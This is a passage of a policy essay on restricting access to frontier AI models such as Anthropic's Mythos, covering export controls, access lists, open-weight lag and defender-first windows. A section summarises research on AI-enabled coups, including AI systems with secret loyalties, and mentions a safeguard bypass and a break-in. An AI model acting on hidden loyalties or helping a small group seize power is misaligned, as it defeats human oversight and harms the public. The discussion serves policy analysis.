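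Howard's argument is weakest where attack is easier than defence. If one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe and 100 million people have the model, there are 100 potential attackers. The well-meaning majority helps only if it can stop nearly all of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt it could do so with engineered viruses. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, so rules needn't be rushed, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2043 below 1%. Mythos Preview appeared less than three years after he wrote, though it isn't transformative in the forecast's sense.

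### Internal use and the risk of a coup

A developer that withholds a finished model can still use it to write code, plan the training of a successor, study competitors or prepare for negotiations with regulators. Meanwhile, outsiders judge the state of AI by older systems. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and withholds each one for eight. In month 13, its best public model is the one it finished in month 0, while its staff are using the one from month 12, two generations later. A legislator who tries the public model that month will learn little about what the company can do.

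The Decoder reported that the people who broke into Mythos Preview also had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. Those models may not have been more powerful, but customers and regulators would normally have no way to check.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious danger of such secrecy in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of 50 participants had a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the plot would have only about an 8% chance of getting past all of them. With three participants and machines doing the rest, the chance would be about 86%. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that can replace people in government and the armed forces.

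"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could seize full control.

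The third route depends on four conditions. AI must become good enough at these tasks to overcome resistance from institutions that have skilled people and weaker AI of their own. One project must get well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its models speed up its own research. A few people within that project, or officials with authority over it, must be able to use the models without the usual safeguards. And nobody else must find out in time to stop them.

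Mythos Preview met few of these conditions. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations at first, and finding flaws in software is only one of the abilities a conspirator would need. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing a model with several independent organisations as a precaution, so they have more reason to object to a developer that keeps a model entirely to itself than to one that gives it to selected partners. Their argument doesn't require everybody to have the weights, as Howard's does, because a legislature, a court and a few rival companies might be enough to check a conspiracy.

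*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this analysis to Project Glasswing. It calls the project a good precedent because Anthropic strengthened important defenders before deploying the model more widely. But it also raises the concern that a few private actors decided who could prepare for threats that might endanger a state.

### Who got Mythos, and who decided

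Banks were among the first to complain about restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as having access, though Bank of America had reportedly had it from the start and other large American banks soon followed. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that had it. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions".

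Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, which was outside the group, disagreed. He said everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. The wait also looked likely to be short. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, that European banks might get the model within days or weeks.

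How much a bank loses by waiting depends on where the flaws are. If JPMorgan finds and reports a flaw in an operating system that every bank uses, its competitors will also benefit from the repair. If the flaw is in JPMorgan's own code, only JPMorgan gains, and a competitor with similar flaws stays exposed until it gets the model.

By late April, Anthropic was no longer deciding alone who got access to Mythos. It proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected, as an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Officials cited security, but some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the newcomers without hampering the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to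 Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The National Security Agency was already using the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The government therefore had its own interest in keeping the list short, even if its security concerns were sincere.

American government agencies were not guaranteed easy access either. In June, technology leaders at federal agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain and use the model, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*.

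The largest dispute began on 12 June. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration it had seen, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American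 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order did not explicitly mention the older Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations could use by then. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco, an American network supplier, and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access, but ENISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps the European Union's 27 countries protect their networks, lost its place. Anthropic had invited ENISA to join before the order. Techzine inferred in *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* that Anthropic was judging each organisation separately, by criteria it had not made public.

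On 26 June the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its government-approved partners the same day. The government mostly lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Fable 5 returned for all users, but Anthropic was still working to widen access to Mythos 5 and said only that it hoped to include foreign partners.

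### How a temporary privilege can become permanent

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain how such measures might grow. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June order had at least the last two features. It cut off every customer because of what a few might do, and officials issued it under export powers, allowing about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*.

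Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to expand because each one leaves a way around it. Withholding one company's model achieves little if a similar one is available through another company's API or as open weights. A government set on keeping the capability rare would have to restrict those too, and then license new models and perhaps control what researchers publish. The next powerful digital technology would raise the same problem, so the controls might never end. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where the controls would stop.

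Governments sometimes give up such powers. American officials eventually relaxed their controls on encryption software, and the June order lasted only weeks. But the end of that order left the government in a stronger position than before, because Anthropic offered it expanded early access to models that could affect national security, along with information about attempts to bypass safeguards.

Early access can also give selected partners a lasting advantage without anyone extending it. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and gives the partners access to each one six months before the public. No exclusive period lasts longer than promised, yet the partners always have a better model than everyone else. OpenAI took one step in such a sequence when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers and, at the same time, its predecessor to many more.

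Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, accept that a short restriction might help defenders prepare. They think open models are only months behind, and they blame weak policymaking for how little governments have done with the time.

### Commercial motives

A developer can profit from restricting a model whether or not the model is dangerous. When computing power is scarce, it makes sense to serve a few valuable customers first. Restricting access also gives rivals fewer chances to copy the model by training on its answers, and a reputation for having something too dangerous to sell may attract investors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who speculated that Anthropic had limited Mythos partly because it had less computing power than its competitors. Subsidising Glasswing with usage credits was expensive, which weakens the case that the restriction was meant to protect revenue,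 although free credits can win customers who pay later.

Commercial motives make a restriction weaker evidence of danger. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the company would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time for business reasons, then seeing a restriction should raise the outsider's estimate of danger from 50% to about 69%. If the company would also restrict a harmless model 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%.

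Companies that favour openness may do so for profit. A firm that rents out servers can gain by giving a model away, because every new user needs somewhere to run it. If the release earns the firm $50 million and causes $200 million of damage to hospitals and their patients, the firm profits even though society as a whole loses $150 million. Howard's support for open models doesn't depend on trusting the companies that publish them, but under his proposal to hold users liable, this firm could ignore the damage.

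### Checks on gatekeepers

An independent board could review the access list and hear appeals. It could have required Anthropic to explain why ENISA lost its invitation while companies kept their access. But a board with the final say would itself be worth capturing. Howard warned that a body licensing frontier models might become the most powerful group in the world, and the White House has been both an overseer and a customer. Including members from several countries and from excluded industries would reduce that danger but slow the board's decisions. Even then, the board couldn't make a government lift an export ban.

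Published criteria would help a rejected applicant tell whether the developer had favoured a business partner, but they wouldn't guarantee a fair choice of who gets access. For example, a rule that every applicant must employ 50 security engineers would admit the largest banks and exclude most hospitals, even if the developer applied it honestly.

If restrictions had fixed end dates, a developer would have to justify each extension in public, so a restriction couldn't continue merely because its beneficiaries liked it. But the date might arrive before defenders had finished their repairs, and it wouldn't stop the developer from giving selected partners exclusive access to one new model after another. A developer could promise not to offer those partners a new model until it had released the previous one to everybody. That would limit the partners' lead to one generation, but it might also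 pressure the developer to release a dangerous model, or keep defenders waiting for a better tool.

Independent evaluators can reduce secrecy without widening access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and on 15 April the British government wrote publicly that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had previously assessed. British banks could learn from this that the threat was real, but they still couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

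Testing a model doesn't reveal what its owner does with it. To detect the kind of plot Davidson and colleagues describe, evaluators would need records of internal use and the freedom to report what they found. Amodei has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which comes closer to this than ordinary pre-release testing. An evaluator with that access might notice executives using an unfiltered model to plan a political campaign, but someone in authority would still have to intervene. Davidson and colleagues count senior officials among the possible conspirators, so they also want several independent institutions to have capable AI of their own.

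## How long withholding delays others, and whom it delays

How soon everyone else can get the same capability another way determines whether a restriction protects people or only favours those on the access list. If organised criminals find a substitute within weeks while hospitals wait a year for an official release, the developer has mostly delayed the people it meant to protect. The restriction may well do more good than harm if the criminals have to wait two years.

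### Routes to a substitute

An actor that can't use a withheld model can train a comparable one if it has the chips, data and researchers, and experience also helps. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives the Chinese company Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for how its fairly small model could match leading American ones. The first GLM model appeared in March 2021, and few companies have worked on one line of models for longer.

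Actors without a laboratory can wait for someone else to publish open weights. They can also steal weights or use someone else's credentials, as the group did that got into Mythos Preview on its first day. A rival developer can ask a hosted model many questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). People a developer would refuse can buy access through an intermediary with an approved account.

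*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats each route to a capability as a separate chance of success. An actor needs only one route to work, so closing one causes a long delay only if the others are slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group would take four years on average to develop the capability independently, two years to steal it, and one year to get it by waiting for suitable open weights. If the chance of success on each route stays constant over time, the yearly rates add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75, and the average wait is 1/1.75 of a year, or about seven months. Perfect security against theft alone would lengthen the wait to just under ten months, while keeping the open weights unpublished alone would lengthen it to sixteen.

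A spy agency can try every route to a powerful model at once, but a small hospital depends on open weights or on the developer's approval. Commey calls this spread through unequal channels "asymmetric proliferation".

### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Toner's argument against permanent denial relied on the falling cost of a fixed capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same process also moves the leaders further on. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing to train a model, and p the model's performance. Hardware turns money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

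p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Because both functions improve over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

In the figures they collect, the computing that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both trends held together, the cost of a given result would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $280 million a year later, and a company with $10 million could train it after a little over three and a half years. By then, the first developer could train a better model for another $1 billion, and the smaller company would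 again need $1 billion to match it. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the reasoning is the same.

According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as with software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The advantage grows if the leader raises its spending faster than its rivals or keeps its algorithms secret. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small advantage may bring large rewards. Pilz and colleagues think dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who could then use those models to build defences before weaker models catch up. They doubt that this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

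A test in late 2026 showed both effects in the use of models, though not in their training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A success typically cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

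### How far open models trail

Publishing weights lets others skip the cost of training, so open models have followed closed ones much faster than the calculation above suggests. Llama-3-405B, an open model from Meta, took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a capable open model of the same kind.

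Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score of model ability compiled by their research group, Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at three months.

The open models were also 8 points behind on the index. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months, not four. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot, another Chinese company, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months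 behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and it was too early to know how long open models would take to reach that level. All of these scores are uncertain by several points.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same pattern with another index. In June, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

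For software security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives more direct evidence. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before.

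AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model about as old as Opus 4.5. AISI therefore reported that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

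Three months later, another estimate was at the upper end of that range. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. He used a security version of the Epoch index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The two organisations used different tests on different models, so the higher number doesn't show that the gap had grown.

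| Source and date | What the models had to do | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many kinds of task | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Many kinds of task | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Mostly building attacks from known flaws | 6–7 months |

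Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress, so the cost per successful attack may differ much less. In November, the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported a similar difference in tests by the company Vals, where a run cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks, and OpenAI's best security model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%.

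People without a data centre have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### From a benchmark lag to an actor's wait

These figures compare the release dates of two models with similar scores. They don't include the time a particular criminal group or hospital needs to obtain a model, run it and put it to use.

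Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use it on Moonshot's servers the same day, but withheld the weights for eleven days, until 27 July. That delay doesn't measure how far the model was behind other developers' models. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3, so most people who can download it can't run it on their own machines.

Kimi K3 was also a poor substitute for the strongest closed models in security work. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it before the weights were released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*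 (Shen, 2026).

A month earlier, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that freely available models made it irrelevant whether Mythos was restricted. The tests don't support that claim on timing. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released that month, was probably the most capable open model in security at the time but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months shouldn't be used to forecast when open models will match Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps it had seen. Restricting Mythos could therefore still delay people who depended on open models, though probably not for long.

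The published lags may also underestimate how long rival developers would take to match a withheld model. The closed models in AISI's comparison were sold publicly, so rivals could query them and learn from the answers, but few of them could do this with Mythos Preview.

Companies that publish weights may hold some abilities back too. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed security-related material from the training of its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test, against 90.5% for a version without the change. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. Even the weakened model did better than its predecessor. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking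 tools. If other companies and governments do the same, the next open substitute could take longer to arrive than the last one.

The lag overstates the delay for anyone who has stolen a model or bought a login, since they don't have to wait for open weights. Defenders may have an account and still be unable to use the model for their work. After the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attackers. Commey reports that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and that the company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Clem Delangue, the company's head, has argued that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang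 can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

### Commey's model of who waits longer

Commey models this dispute as a comparison of two rates. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S per year, and the many scattered defenders find one at a rate λ_D. If each rate stays constant, the chance that a group has a substitute by year t is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

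Now suppose the developer releases the model at once, and let q be how useful the capability is to a group. The release adds nothing by year t for those who would have found a substitute anyway, so each group's expected gain is

q · e^(−λt).

After one year, this is 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders. Release gives both groups more capability, but defenders gain more because they would have waited longer. Over the whole period of restriction, adversaries also have more access than defenders, on average, exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

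The result can easily reverse. If defenders found substitutes quickly (λ_D = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ_S = 0.2), release would add 0.82q for adversaries after a year and only 0.22q for defenders. Even if adversaries found substitutes faster, they could still gain more from release if the capability were several times as useful to them as to defenders. A third group, opportunistic attackers with little money or skill, may have almost no chance of finding a substitute. Release would then give them nearly the full q, so restriction would delay them the most.

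Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which is hard to reconcile with public release, the best-measured route. When Z.ai publishes a model, criminals and hospitals can download it on the same day. A large difference between λ_S and λ_D would have to come from theft, bought access, hardware or skill, and nobody has measured how quickly those work. Commey acknowledges that his mathematical model leaves out shared events like a public release, but he also tries a version in which both groups get a released model together and need time to put it to use. In that version, at his baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

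He also calculates how fast adversaries must be before open release becomes better than permanent control, in a simpler version where harm rises in proportion to capability. Let θ be the advantage that control would have if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a share of all the harm they would do with the capability from the start. With a yearly discount rate ρ, release is better once λ_S exceeds

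ρθ/(1 − θ).

With his discount rate of 0.35, release is better at a θ of 50% only if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average, and at a θ of 80% only if they need less than about eight and a half months. If release adds enough casual misuse and irreversible loss to bring θ to 100%, control is better however fast adversaries are. Large enough benefits of other kinds make release better even when adversaries are slow.

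### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey supposes that defenders finish at a rate μ per year. For a window of τ years, the chance of success is then

μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if there is no time limit. The part in brackets accounts for the chance that the window closes before either finishes. Defenders need an average of 4.8 months when μ = 2.5 and two years when μ = 0.5. Adversaries need an average of three months when λ_S = 4.

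| Length of window | Fast defenders, slow adversaries (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

In both cases a second year adds very little, because somebody has usually won the race by then. A developer that wants better odds would do more by helping defenders work faster.

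The assumption of a constant rate affects the result. Suppose adversaries need seven months on average, close to the longest recent lags for open models. If their chance of success is the same every month, fast defenders with a one-year window finish first 58% of the time, because some adversaries succeed in the first few weeks. If all the adversaries wait for open weights that arrive after exactly seven months, the same defenders finish first 77% of the time. A defender-first window is therefore more promising against people who rely on published models than against thieves, who might succeed on the first day.

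The formula describes one typical group of defenders. It leaves out faulty repairs, leaks from the selected users, and the share of the world's software that the group protects. How quickly real defenders finish has to be measured separately.

### How the policies rank

Commey compares four release policies: permanent controlled access; a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards; immediate release of open weights with the same safeguards; and immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefit minus its harm, with later years counting for less, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, which in the baseline case still deter 62% of casual misuse but make the model 13% less useful for defence.

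He then varies thirteen inputs over chosen ranges and records which policy comes first at each of 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Score at baseline | First place, reference ranges | First place, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
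| Minimally restricted weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but it is only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. He capped the window at two years, so he warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

The percentages depend on which combinations he chose to include, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access comes first in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in about a third when they are wide. Within the reference ranges, its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least casual misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries makes less difference, with controlled access coming first in 25.3% of cases where they are slowest and 12.9% where they are fastest.

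*Who Does Withholding Delay?* is a single-author preprint, and its author describes the model's parameter values as illustrative. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how soon access turns into working protection, and how many attackers only a public release would enable. The model is most useful for showing which measurements would settle a disagreement. For example, people who believe restriction mainly delays criminals and people who believe it mainly delays hospitals disagree about λ_S and λ_D, and a developer could start collecting evidence on both.

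It is much less useful for judging the long-run outcome. At a yearly discount rate of 35%, a harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today, and a loss that continued forever would count for less than three undiscounted years of that loss. Ord's framework gives a good year in the distant future the same weight as a good year now.

Commey's comparison can still account for permanent effects through the one-time cost, but the user has to supply the number. The baseline cost is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. Nearly doubling it would put permanent control ahead of immediate release, and roughly tripling it would put control ahead of the defender-first window as well. Someone who thinks published weights carry even a small risk of irrecoverable catastrophe could easily justify a larger increase. The baseline also sets this cost at zero for controlled access, which someone worried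 about a coup by the gatekeepers would not accept.

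## Whether defenders finish before the capability spreads

A head start protects people only if they are running repaired software before attackers get the same capability by another route. Commey's formula for a defender-first window is based on this condition. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried such windows in 2026 with models that find software flaws. Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades, whenever they found a flaw that nobody else seemed to know about.

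### A deadline for a single flaw

A researcher who publishes a new flaw as soon as they find it informs both users and attackers. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not they have fixed the flaw. The industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if the maintainers release a patch within those 90 days, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

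Arora, Telang and Xu worked out the best length for the private period in which the vendor is supposed to write a patch. Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure. The danger in disclosure is that somebody else finds the flaw before the vendor has patched it, and in a defender-first window it is that adversaries find a substitute model before defenders have put protection in place.

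Consider a hypothetical vendor that can patch a flaw in two months if it hurries but takes eight without a deadline, while attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding the flaw themselves. Without a deadline, the chance that they find it before the patch is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. If a three-month deadline makes the vendor finish in three months, the chance falls to about 6%. A one-month deadline would be worse, because the researcher would publish the flaw before the vendor could patch it. The benefit comes entirely from making the vendor work faster. If the vendor takes eight months regardless, publishing after three mostly helps attackers, unless users can protect themselves in the meantime by switching off the faulty feature.

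Keeping a flaw private for longer is more dangerous when other people are likely to find it too. If the chance of that is 10% a month, it reaches 27% over three months instead of 6%. AI tools have probably raised the real figure. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, who had seen several cases of a researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

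Secrets can also leak. On 17 November 2026 the research firm Calif published a flaw in Java, which runs on many web servers, earlier than planned because word had got out. Oracle and OpenJDK, which maintain Java, released repairs the same afternoon, Hackaday reported. The month before, a leak had forced the maintainers of the PHP programming language to rush out a repair for another flaw Calif had found. Publication sped up these releases, but the maintainers already knew about the flaws, so neither case shows how a vendor that hasn't started work on a repair would respond.

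Once maintainers release a patch, users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google found at least one hacking operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Users who take 45 days to install a patch are probably less safe than they used to be.

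### Project Glasswing from April to November

Before Glasswing, Anthropic used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. But Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting what it found. When Anthropic had it attack Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since repaired, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment.

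On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Willison (2026) quoted those figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison, an independent software developer, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was good publicity but that Anthropic's caution was justified. He checked the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw himself and found that the maintainers had patched it on 25 March, thirteen days before the announcement.

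Anthropic reported on 22 May that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models of similar strength within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the enlarged programme reached only a small fraction of them directly. The rest would benefit when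 they installed fixes that Glasswing partners had made to shared software.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. Yet by 12 June, when the American government ordered it to suspend access, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and kept only the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. It relied on safeguards in Fable 5, rather than a list of approved users, to stop attackers. The public release came only about two months after the Glasswing announcement, but most of the world's software maintainers did not have Mythos Preview during that time.

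On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source software at its maintainers' request and sends them the results to judge for themselves, without human review beforehand. By then Anthropic's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

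### Found, confirmed, patched and installed

The best public figures cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source software and exclude what partners find and fix in their products. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures for reports and patches come from an earlier version, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

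| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewers confirmed it was real | 1,587, counting only flaws the model rated serious | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No count | No count |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings by November and confirmed 94.2%, so false alarms are rare. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The models overrate severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

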